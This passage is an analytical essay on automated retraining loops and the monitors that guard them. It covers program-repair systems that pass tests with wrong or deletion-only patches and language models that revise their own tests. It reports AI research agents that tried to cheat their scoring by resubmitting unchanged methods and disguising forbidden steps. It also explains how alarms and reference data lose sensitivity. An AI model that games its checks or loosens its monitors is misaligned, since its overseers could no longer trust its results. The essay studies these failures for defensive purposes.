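One of Ashby's demonstrations ended in a similar way. He connected two units of the homeostat so that magnet 1 pushed magnet 2 through a stepping switch, then displaced magnet 1 repeatedly. Whenever the switch transmitted a large push, magnet 2 reached its critical state and the switch moved to a new position. After four moves, the switch reached a position that transmitted too little of the push to bring magnet 2 to its critical state, and the switch stayed there. Ashby saw this as a model of habituation, in which an animal's response to a repeated stimulus fades.

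This was a real improvement for magnet 2, because its own position had to stay within limits. But if magnet 2 had been a gauge of magnet 1, the machine would have settled on a gauge that no longer worked.

### Program repair

Automated program repair is a good test of the first part of the argument. A repair system receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It changes the code until all the tests pass, then stops. Researchers call a change to the code a patch, and they call a patch plausible if it passes all the tests. Unlike a bank with a quiet alarm, researchers can examine a plausible patch to find out whether it is correct.

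Qi, Long and colleagues did this for three well-known repair systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015).

| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

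More than half of the reported fixes didn't produce the right output even on the test inputs. This was mainly because some of the tests checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal of success, and not whether its output was correct.

Most of the plausible patches were wrong too. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. These patches removed functions that the tests barely covered, and some introduced security holes. They resemble model B, which keeps the missed-fraud rate down by refusing payments. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as any other system.

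GenProg was meant to guide its search by the number of tests that a patch passed. But the faulty program usually failed only one test, so the search had no partial progress to follow. RSRepair, which searched at random, reportedly found patches faster. GenProg was therefore probably close to a pure filter, and a low value of a explains its poor results better than training against the test does. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could reach only three of those patches. The benchmark also contributed to the poor results, since 36 of the defects were really deliberate changes to what the program did.

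Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with corrected and stronger tests on the defects where it had produced incorrect patches, and it found no patches. A stricter test lowers q, but the loop still can't find a correct solution that is missing from its search. A retraining pipeline in the same position would keep retraining until someone intervened.

Newer systems use large language models trained on a great deal of human code, and a much larger share of their plausible patches is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three such systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the patches that passed those tests failed when Wang and colleagues ran the full set. They also used a program to search for inputs on which a patch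 and the developers' own fix behaved differently, and it found such inputs for 29.6% of the patches. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all plausible patches are incorrect.

One of the incorrect patches came close to silencing an alarm. A mathematics program wrongly rejected some points because its check for imaginary coordinates was faulty in one mode. The developers corrected the check, while the repair system made the program skip it in that mode. The error message disappeared and the tests passed, but the program now accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

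Qi and colleagues found in 2015 that between 10% and 20% of the defects with a plausible patch had a correct one. In a study ten years later, on a different benchmark, about 89% of plausible patches were correct. Better candidate patches presumably account for much of the change, since the tests in both studies had serious gaps.

AI-written code does worse under stricter standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests, after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise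 their work after feedback, as a human developer could. Maintainers can also reject a patch that works, for example if it is badly written. For the selection argument, the figure therefore comes closer to measuring intended behaviour in a broad sense than to measuring correctness.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, tested three language models on 832 bugs from Java programs. Depending on the model and the task, 21.0% to 55.9% of the patches passed the developers' tests. The researchers examined 812 repairs by hand and found 72.7% faulty, including some that had passed every test. The 72.7% also includes patches that failed the tests, so it can't be compared with the 11% from Wang and colleagues.

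*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that found the problem less serious than previously assumed, and on that basis uses passing the tests as its main measure of success. This is defensible for comparing systems if wrong patches are about equally common in all of them, but less so for a loop that installs whatever passes.

### Repairs refined until they pass

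In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) come close to a direct comparison of filtering and training against a test. They had one program write a patch for each of 449 problems and another write a test from the problem's description. If the patch failed the test, they gave a language model the test and the error logs, and it revised the code or the test, up to 15 times. They kept the developers' own tests hidden until the end.

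| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the written test at first | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed only after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |

Patches that the model had revised until they passed were two to three times as likely to be wrong. The argument about q predicts this, but the difficulty of the problems could also explain it. The revised patches were all for problems on which the first attempt had failed, and these were probably harder, so a would have been lower from the start.

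A variant of the experiment gives some support to the second explanation. When the models were told only that a patch had failed and did not see the test or the extra information, 8 of Claude's 14 revised patches and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 still failed the hidden tests. If access to the test were the main problem, these shares should have been clearly lower. But a pass-or-fail signal may be enough to steer the revisions, as Ahmed and colleagues suspect, and the numbers are too small to be conclusive.

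The loop could also change its own test. In 4 of Claude's 22 successful revisions and 6 of GPT-4o's, the model changed either the test alone or both the test and the code. Some of these changes may have been proper corrections, because the written tests were imperfect too. But a loop that can change its test can pass it without improving the code, just as a pipeline that can change its monitor can end an alarm without improving the model.

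### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), however, found in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that searching against a measure need not spoil it, at least when the measure is broad. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, they had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. For the best method, the table gives the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

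| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
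| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent looked at the results so far, proposed a method and wrote the code. If a second program approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents used these scores to choose later methods, but they never saw the test questions.

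The overall score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed, which is zero if a model fails to improve on even one benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability. These rules work like a set of alarms, any one of which can fire on its own.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues then used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and checked the chosen methods independently with Petri, a program that holds adversarial conversations with a model and grades its behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on nearly every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

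The breadth of the score seems to have mattered. When the agents searched on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On three other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 69.4%, 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means it made the model worse. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each searched on a different benchmark. All three made progress on their own, but their winning methods had almost no effect on the others on average.

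The jailbreak experiment also produced a close counterpart of model B. A model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the gap and the accepted ones only 43.1%. The worst of the rejected models complied with 6% of harmless requests. Without the check for excessive refusals, a loop that kept the highest-scoring model would have kept one like these.

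Searching for the highest score brought little extra benefit. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7 on Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 2.5, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the mid-ranked method (5.4) and the top-ranked method (5.7) were about equal. The comparison covers only four methods for each of the two failures, and Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gains level off. If they do, a loop loses little by stopping at the first adequate model.

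The agents sometimes tried to cheat. A monitor that read the records afterwards flagged 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that chance would give it a better score. Others imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

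The study is more encouraging about search in general than about retraining pipelines. The agents couldn't alter the benchmarks or reach the hidden data, whereas in some pipelines replacing the model changes the monitor. The benchmarks also stayed the same throughout, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. In another experiment, they had agents improve an early version of a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, using the Petri score as the target, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. The best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

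## When the model changes the data it is judged on

A deployed model's decisions affect which outcomes the operators see, and sometimes the outcomes themselves, so live data, unlike a fixed benchmark, depend on the model being judged. An alarm metric can therefore return to its range because a new model has changed the data, even if that model's decisions are no better.

### Refused cases have no outcome

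Customers dispute the fraudulent payments a model misses, and those disputes provide labels, but a blocked payment usually leaves no label. A refused loan doesn't leave one either, because the applicant has no loan to repay or default on.

Over several retrainings, the model can keep adding blocks without removing old ones. Suppose that each month thieves target a new category of purchase that makes up 1% of payments, and move on once the model blocks it. After they leave, nearly all purchases in that category are honest, but the model still blocks them, so the pipeline gets no new labels showing that they are honest. If it keeps the old fraud cases in its training data, the model will be blocking an extra 12% of payments after a year, even though the missed-fraud rate returned to its range after every retraining.

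The operators also have to decide what to do with blocked payments when they train the next model. Models A and B each caught 440 of the 500 frauds. If the operators left blocked payments out, the new training data would contain the 60 missed frauds but none of the 440 caught ones. A replacement trained only on these data might approve the kinds of fraud that its predecessor caught. If it did, the alarm would fire, disputes would supply labels, and the next model would learn to block those frauds again.

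The other option is to count every blocked payment as a fraud.

| Per day, with blocked payments counted as fraud | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments labelled as fraud | 1,060 | 8,060 |
| Honest payments among them | 560 (53%) | 7,560 (94%) |
| Apparent share of frauds caught | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| True share of frauds caught | 88% | 88% |
| Apparent error rate | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| True error rate | 0.62% | 7.62% |

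On these labels, model B looks better than model A, and its replacement would learn mostly from its mistakes.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, cite a proof of a similar effect in policing. If a city sends police to each district in proportion to the crime they discover there, all the police eventually end up in the district that had slightly more crime at the start. Police discover crime where they are, so the other districts gradually disappear from the data.

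### Treatment that prevents the predicted outcome

Hospitals usually do learn the outcome, but the model may have changed it. Suppose a model predicts that a certain kind of patient has a 30% risk of dying of sepsis, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The treatment prevents two thirds of the deaths, so only 10% of these patients die.

The monitor now compares a predicted 30% with an observed 10%, and the alarm fires. The pipeline retrains on recent patients, and the new model predicts 10%. It passes the acceptance test because its predictions match the recent deaths better than the old model's do. Once it is in service, the warnings stop, doctors no longer give the treatment, and the death rate goes back to 30%. The alarm fires again, and the next model predicts 30%. Each model fits the patients in its training data but not the patients who come after them.

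*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the general problem. If doctors already act on a risk score, the score is one of the causes of the outcomes in the data. A new score trained on these data is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one, because the old score no longer influences treatment. Including the treatment as a feature would help only if some similar patients had gone untreated. If doctors treat every patient above the threshold, the data contain no such cases.

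Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), using 130,000 intensive care admissions. The records came from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three scenarios.

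| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a new model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital introduces both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

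Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model does not flag. Gotkine (2023) reports in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* that the loss in the first scenario was measured at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. The retrained model therefore had to raise more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths. If its specificity had fallen by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, the share of survivors with a false alarm would have doubled from 20% to 40%.

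In the second scenario, the model that predicts death had never been in service, and the damage came from a different model. A hospital that monitors each model separately could see the damage without finding its cause. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording when and how predictions influence treatment, because most proposed remedies need that information.

The figures come from a simulation, which requires assumptions about how doctors respond to a prediction and how well the treatment works. These assumptions may account for the wide ranges.

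### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In an example from Adam and colleagues, a model wrongly classifies an intensive care patient as terminally ill. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, where the patient dies. The record now shows a correct prediction, and the next model trains on it. Adam and colleagues call this error amplification, and use p for the probability that a false alarm becomes a recorded outcome. When a pipeline counts every blocked payment as fraud, p = 1.

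The simulation used about 31,000 patient records from a hospital dataset to predict death within 48 hours. The researchers trained neural networks on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated them each year and tested them on the following year's patients. In most of the experiments p was 1, so every false alarm entered the next training set as a death.

The decision threshold made a large difference. The threshold with the best initial F1 score flagged 19% of the patients who would have survived. A stricter threshold flagged 9% and had a slightly lower F1 at first, but on average it led to better models after 2002. More complex networks deteriorated more when false alarms were common, because they fitted the false labels more closely.

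Human correction helped more than expected. Adam and colleagues compared two models. The first wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, and half of these errors, chosen at random, were corrected. The second wrongly flagged 10%, and none of its errors were corrected. Both put about the same number of false labels into the first update, but the model with corrections deteriorated less.

While such a model deteriorates, its performance on the recorded labels can look stable or even improve, so an alarm based on those labels may never fire. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs the model without showing anyone its predictions, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because predictions can't change outcomes if nobody acts on them.

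A model can cause harm even when its original predictions are accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients the treatment would have helped.

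The opposite case is a model that finds patients at high risk of a heart attack so that doctors can give them preventive medication. The table uses invented numbers for both cases, with patient groups of equal size.

| | Before the model | With the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiotherapy** | | |
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
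| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| **Heart attacks** | | |
| Heart attacks, low-risk patients | 10% | 10% |
| Heart attacks, high-risk patients | 30% | 15% |
| Heart attacks, all patients | 20% | 12.5% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The radiotherapy model's AUC rises because the patients it ranks lowest now do even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The heart attack model's AUC falls because the medication brings the two groups closer together.

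Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group's outcomes get worse. They prove that a model can be both. Their proof covers a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Treatment can change for only one of the two groups in this setting, so the earlier policy and the direction of the change in AUC together show whether the model did harm.

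| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A high AUC before deployment does not rule out harm, since the proof does not depend on it. In the simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects. The study used no patient data, so it doesn't show how common such models are. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite a real policy of the same form, in which doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects.

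*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another way the harm can grow, through the same ratchet as in the fraud example. Suppose a hospital does not offer ECMO, which oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's data will not show it, because none of them receive the treatment.

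### What unchanged calibration implies

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also studied calibration. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on past patients, so that its prediction for patients with feature x equals their past rate of the outcome. Let T₀(x) be 1 if doctors used to treat these patients and 0 if not, and let T₁(x) be the same under the new policy. The rate then changes by

(T₁(x) − T₀(x)) × (rate with treatment − rate without treatment)

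The model stays calibrated only if this product is zero for every x. This means that, for each x, either doctors treat patients with that x as before or the treatment makes no difference to them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

This conclusion is slightly too strong, because treatments have harms that the predicted outcome doesn't include. If radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, withdrawing it from those patients based on a model's predictions would spare them the side effects without changing their survival or the model's calibration.

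### What each alarm would keep

The two examples give an alarm on each measure something to keep and something to reject.

| When the alarm fires | Harmful radiotherapy model | Helpful heart attack model | Model that changes no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC falls | Kept | Rejected | Kept |
| Calibration worsens | Rejected | Rejected | Kept |
| Patients' outcomes worsen | Rejected | Kept | Kept |

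Unlike the AUC alarm, the calibration alarm rejects the harmful radiotherapy model, but the retrained model leads to the same policy. It predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital still doesn't treat them, and 20% survive. Because the prediction is now correct, the alarm doesn't go off, and the harmful policy becomes a terminal configuration.

The retrained heart attack model predicts a 15% risk for the high-risk group. If doctors give the medication only above 20%, they stop giving it to these patients, their heart attack rate returns to 30%, and the alarm fires again. With these numbers, the loop repeatedly abandons the helpful policy for the harmful one.

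An alarm on patients' outcomes would sort the two models correctly, but Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that outcomes also change for other reasons, such as a change in another hospital policy. They also note that guidance from the US and European medicines regulators on monitoring these models focuses on predictive performance, the kind of measure that fails here.

### Stable and optimal models

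Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change their own data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Let θ stand for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of the data once the model with those weights is in use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

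PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data this model brings about. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back. A stable model therefore resembles a terminal configuration, though a loop that stops retraining when its alarm stops sounding may do so before it reaches a stable model.

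An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the stable model need not be the best one. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The model predicts that an event has probability 0.5 + θX, but the prediction also affects the event, whose true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX. Here ε is the strength of the model's influence. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and what happens (1 or 0). The stable and optimal values are

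θ(stable) = μ/(1 − ε)  and  θ(optimal) = μ/(1 − 2ε)

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, each retraining sets θ to 0.2 plus a fifth of its previous value. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Predicted probability when X = 1 | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual probability when X = 1 | 75% | 76.7% |
| Average loss | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

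The optimal model's predictions are further from 50% than the event's actual probability. They also push that probability further from 50%, which makes the event easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the loss from poor calibration. If retraining started from the optimal model, the next round would change θ from 0.333 to 0.267.

"Optimal" refers only to prediction error. In the radiotherapy example, treating everyone and predicting their survival correctly gives an average squared error of 0.24. The harmful policy with retrained predictions gives 0.20, although ten fewer patients per hundred survive.

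Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

In this general version, ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the weights, γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss (strong convexity), and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change. After each retraining, the distance to the stable model is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. The theorem does not cover most neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights.

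If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. The retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, much as the sepsis model alternates between 30% and 10%. In both cases, a small change in the prediction has a large effect if it crosses a threshold. The response would be smoother in a hospital whose patients are spread over many levels of risk, because only a few would cross the threshold at each retraining.

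Retraining can also converge to a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and optimal weights are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how strongly the loss depends on the data. When this bound is small, the stable model is nearly as good as the best one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where the only stable model has the highest performative risk. This happens when ε is more than half of the limit γ/β, including values at which retraining reliably converges. The gap between this model and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

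*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) extends the guarantee a little by analysing retraining on data from several past rounds instead of only the last. With two rounds, its bound guarantees convergence for effects about a third stronger than with one. The advantage disappears at five rounds, and beyond that the guarantee covers fewer cases than with one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, restates the original theorem and its conditions.

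In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model's results on a sample carry over to a wider population when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. For example, an app's recommendations might be followed by existing users but put off potential ones. They find a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They also find that retraining on a sample the model has distorted can improve the guarantees on how well its results carry over.

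### How large the effect is

One objection is that many models hardly affect their data. A forecast of server load, like ING's, does not change the load unless operators move work because of it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes performative predictions as common, occurring whenever a prediction concerns people, but a common effect can still be small. The theory partly supports the objection, since retraining converges to a model close to the best one when ε is small enough.

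The sepsis example also depends on the warnings greatly reducing deaths. If doctors acted on only half of the warnings and the treatment prevented a fifth of the deaths among treated patients, the death rate would fall from 30% to 27%. The retrained model would predict 27%, which is still above the 20% threshold, so the warnings would continue and patients would be no worse off.

Most of the evidence on the size of this effect comes from simulations that assume how people respond to the model. Adam and colleagues mainly studied the worst case, in which every false alarm comes true. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit data, but used a formula to simulate how applicants would change their features to get a better score. Adam and colleagues also cite evidence from a deployed system, though it was analysed after the fact. That analysis found that house price estimates on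 the property website Zillow amplified errors, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate.

The objection is much weaker for refused cases, because they distort the data even if nobody reacts to the model. Models A and B each remove 440 of the 500 daily frauds from the confirmed labels. Model A does this by blocking only 1% of payments, so a model can appear to have little effect on its data and still remove 88% of the cases that matter most for training.

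## How the monitor loses sensitivity

Monitor sensitivity is the probability that the alarm fires when the model has departed from intended behaviour. If sensitivity falls, the alarm can stop firing even though the live data and the model's errors have not changed. Ashby's homeostat shows how this can happen without anyone intending it.

### Habituation

In the habituation experiment described earlier, the homeostat's switch stopped at a position that passed on too little of Ashby's push for magnet 2 to reach its critical state. Ashby's general explanation was that large responses in a system with feedback tend to destroy the conditions that made them large, because they reach a critical state and change the parameters. Small responses leave the parameters unchanged, so the conditions that made them small remain.

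Ashby cites Humphrey's experiments on snails, which withdraw into their shells when someone taps the surface they are on. After enough taps, they stop reacting. Light taps produced this effect early, but heavy ones postponed it indefinitely. If fatigue were the cause, heavy taps would have produced it sooner, since they cause more vigorous withdrawals.

Like the snails, the homeostat's switch would take longer to adapt to a stronger push. Suppose its 25 positions transmit fractions of the push spread evenly between 0 and 1, and magnet 2 reaches its critical state when it receives more than 0.2 units. With a push of 1 unit, about five positions keep the magnet within its limits. With a push of 4 units, only about one does, and finding it takes three times as many moves on average. A pipeline that lost sensitivity in this way would probably stop detecting small faults well before large ones.

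Animals can also escape a stimulus at the expense of something they need. *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube, can avoid an irritant by withdrawing into the tube, but it can't feed there. The biologist H. S. Jennings, whose observations Ashby used, thought that such an animal keeps changing its behaviour until something relieves the injury. Withdrawal relieves it for as long as the animal stays inside, even though the animal would eventually starve.

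Another of Ashby's examples is a rat on an electrified grid, which tries one movement after another until it presses a pedal that stops the shocks. In his account, the search ends when the rat's skin receptors become less excited. Pressing the pedal achieves this, but so would standing on something that insulated the rat's paws, even though the current would still be on.

Ashby's rule requires feedback. Magnet 2 lost its sensitivity because its own response moved the switch that controlled its input. If Ashby had soldered the input connection in place, repeated pushes would not have weakened the magnet's response. A pipeline can therefore habituate only if an alarm leads to a change in some part of the monitor.

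### Reference data that follow the drift

The reference data are the part most likely to change. *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026) describes retraining itself as a reset of the reference distribution. Suppose a feature with two values drifts slowly, and the bank replaces both the model and the reference after each step. The table gives the population stability index.

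| Split between the two values | Index against the latest reference | Index against the first reference |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 70/30 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 80/20 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

Measured against the latest reference, the index always stays well below DataRobot's default threshold of 0.15. But the total change from the first reference, which was 50/50, is far above even 0.25, the typical threshold in *SmartMLOps Studio* (2025), a design for a development tool that can retrain and deploy models without manual intervention.

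The alarm on this feature can't have caused these resets, because it never fired. If it alone controlled retraining, the reference would have stayed at 50/50 and the alarm would have fired at 70/30. The drift stays hidden only if something else triggers model replacement more often, such as a schedule, an accuracy alarm or a shift in another feature. DataRobot's multiple retraining policies make this easy to set up.

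A monitor can have the same weakness without any retraining. Rahman and Tabassum's drift score compares adjacent time windows, so a change spread evenly over their nine years of loans would appear only as a series of small changes.

A moving reference is still right for some purposes. A bank that wants to know whether a model trained on 80/20 data is still receiving that kind of data should compare the incoming data with an 80/20 reference. But this comparison doesn't show how far the data, or the model's decisions, have moved from anything the operators approved. In the earlier example of creep, the blocked share rose from 1% to about 8% over 22 replacements. The two-bin index on decisions would stay below 0.001 at every replacement if the reference were updated each time, but it would reach 0.155 if the reference remained the first model's decisions.

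Shikhman compared two retraining policies on four data streams by their loss, where lower is better. One policy retrained a simple classifier at every time step. The other, an alarm with resets, retrained it only when the features had moved unusually far from the reference, and then replaced the reference too.

| Data | Loss, retraining at every step | Loss, retraining on an alarm | Retrainings on an alarm, as a share of steps |
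|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15% |
| Stock market | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeats | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

On three of the streams, the alarm policy did about as well with far fewer retrainings. The stock market result means little, because forecasting 50% every day would give a loss of 0.693, lower than either policy's. On heartbeats, the alarm policy's loss was two and a half times as high. Shikhman attributes this to changes in the relation between features and labels, which an alarm on the features alone can miss. Resets may have contributed, but there is no way to tell because the experiment didn't include a version with a fixed reference.

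### Thresholds that rise

Operators often have good reason to loosen a threshold, because false alarms are costly. For the fraud model that misses an average of 80 frauds a day, raising the threshold from 10 to 11 missed frauds per 10,000 approved payments reduces false alarms from about six a year to fewer than one every two years.

This change reduces the monitor's sensitivity modestly. A model that misses an average of 104 frauds a day, slightly more than the old threshold allowed, would set off the alarm on about one day in three instead of two in three. It would still very probably do so within a week.

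Repeating the change is more dangerous. Suppose fraud gets harder to detect, and the best model the bank can train misses 100 frauds a day. The alarm now fires about one day in five and retraining doesn't help, so the bank raises the threshold to 13, which cuts alarms to about one a year. Because the threshold has moved with the model, it no longer protects against creep as a fixed limit would, and the bank now misses twice as many frauds as the 50 a day it started with.

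The pressure on the alarm threshold is mostly upward, because a false alarm interrupts someone's work while a missed failure leaves no entry in the log. An employee who raises the threshold after every run of unwelcome alarms and never lowers it is part of the loop, in the same sense that Ashby was when he trained the homeostat by fixed rules.

Some alarms adjust themselves. Shikhman compares each reading sₜ with a running mean μₜ and a running variance vₜ, which the system updates each time:

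μₜ = (1 − α)μₜ₋₁ + αsₜ

vₜ = (1 − α)vₜ₋₁ + α(sₜ − μₜ)²

The alarm fires when the reading is more than two running standard deviations above the running mean, that is, when

(sₜ − μₜ)/√vₜ > 2

In the experiments, α was about 0.014, which means that a reading's weight in the mean halves every 50 steps.

This alarm responds to changes in the reading but has no fixed limit on the reading's level. Suppose the reading jumps and then stays at the higher level. The alarm fires at once, but the new level gradually enters the mean and the variance. If there is no random noise, the ratio drops below 2 after about 16 readings, even if nobody has addressed the cause.

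A steady rise is even harder to detect. If the reading increases by the same amount each time, the mean eventually trails it by a constant gap. The standard deviation grows until it equals that gap, so the ratio settles at 1. The alarm may fire early in the rise, but after that only noise can set it off, however high the reading goes.

This probably does little harm in Shikhman's experiments, where the first alarm leads to immediate retraining. It would matter more at a bank that computes one reading a day and takes three weeks to train and deploy a model. The alarm would already have stopped by the time the bank deployed the new model, so the model would seem to have fixed the problem.

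The fraud figures show the effect that loosening the monitor can have, but not how often operators loosen it. Still, DataRobot's advice to exclude features that are likely to drift suggests that too many alarms are a common complaint.

### Confidence as the alarm

An alarm that fires when too many payments get middling scores can lose sensitivity if the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

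Suppose an update triples the log-odds of every fraud score. A score of 70% becomes 93%, and a score of 30% becomes 7%. With a decision threshold of 50%, every payment gets the same decision as before, so the model makes the same errors. But far fewer scores are now near 50%, so the alarm is less likely to fire.

Some systems deliberately raise the model's confidence. Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model on each batch of live inputs without using labels. A widely used method called Tent changes some of the model's weights to reduce the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how evenly they spread probability over the possible answers. Lower entropy means higher confidence. Tent is meant to help the model cope with unfamiliar images, but it affects a confidence alarm in the same way as training the model to pass the alarm's test.

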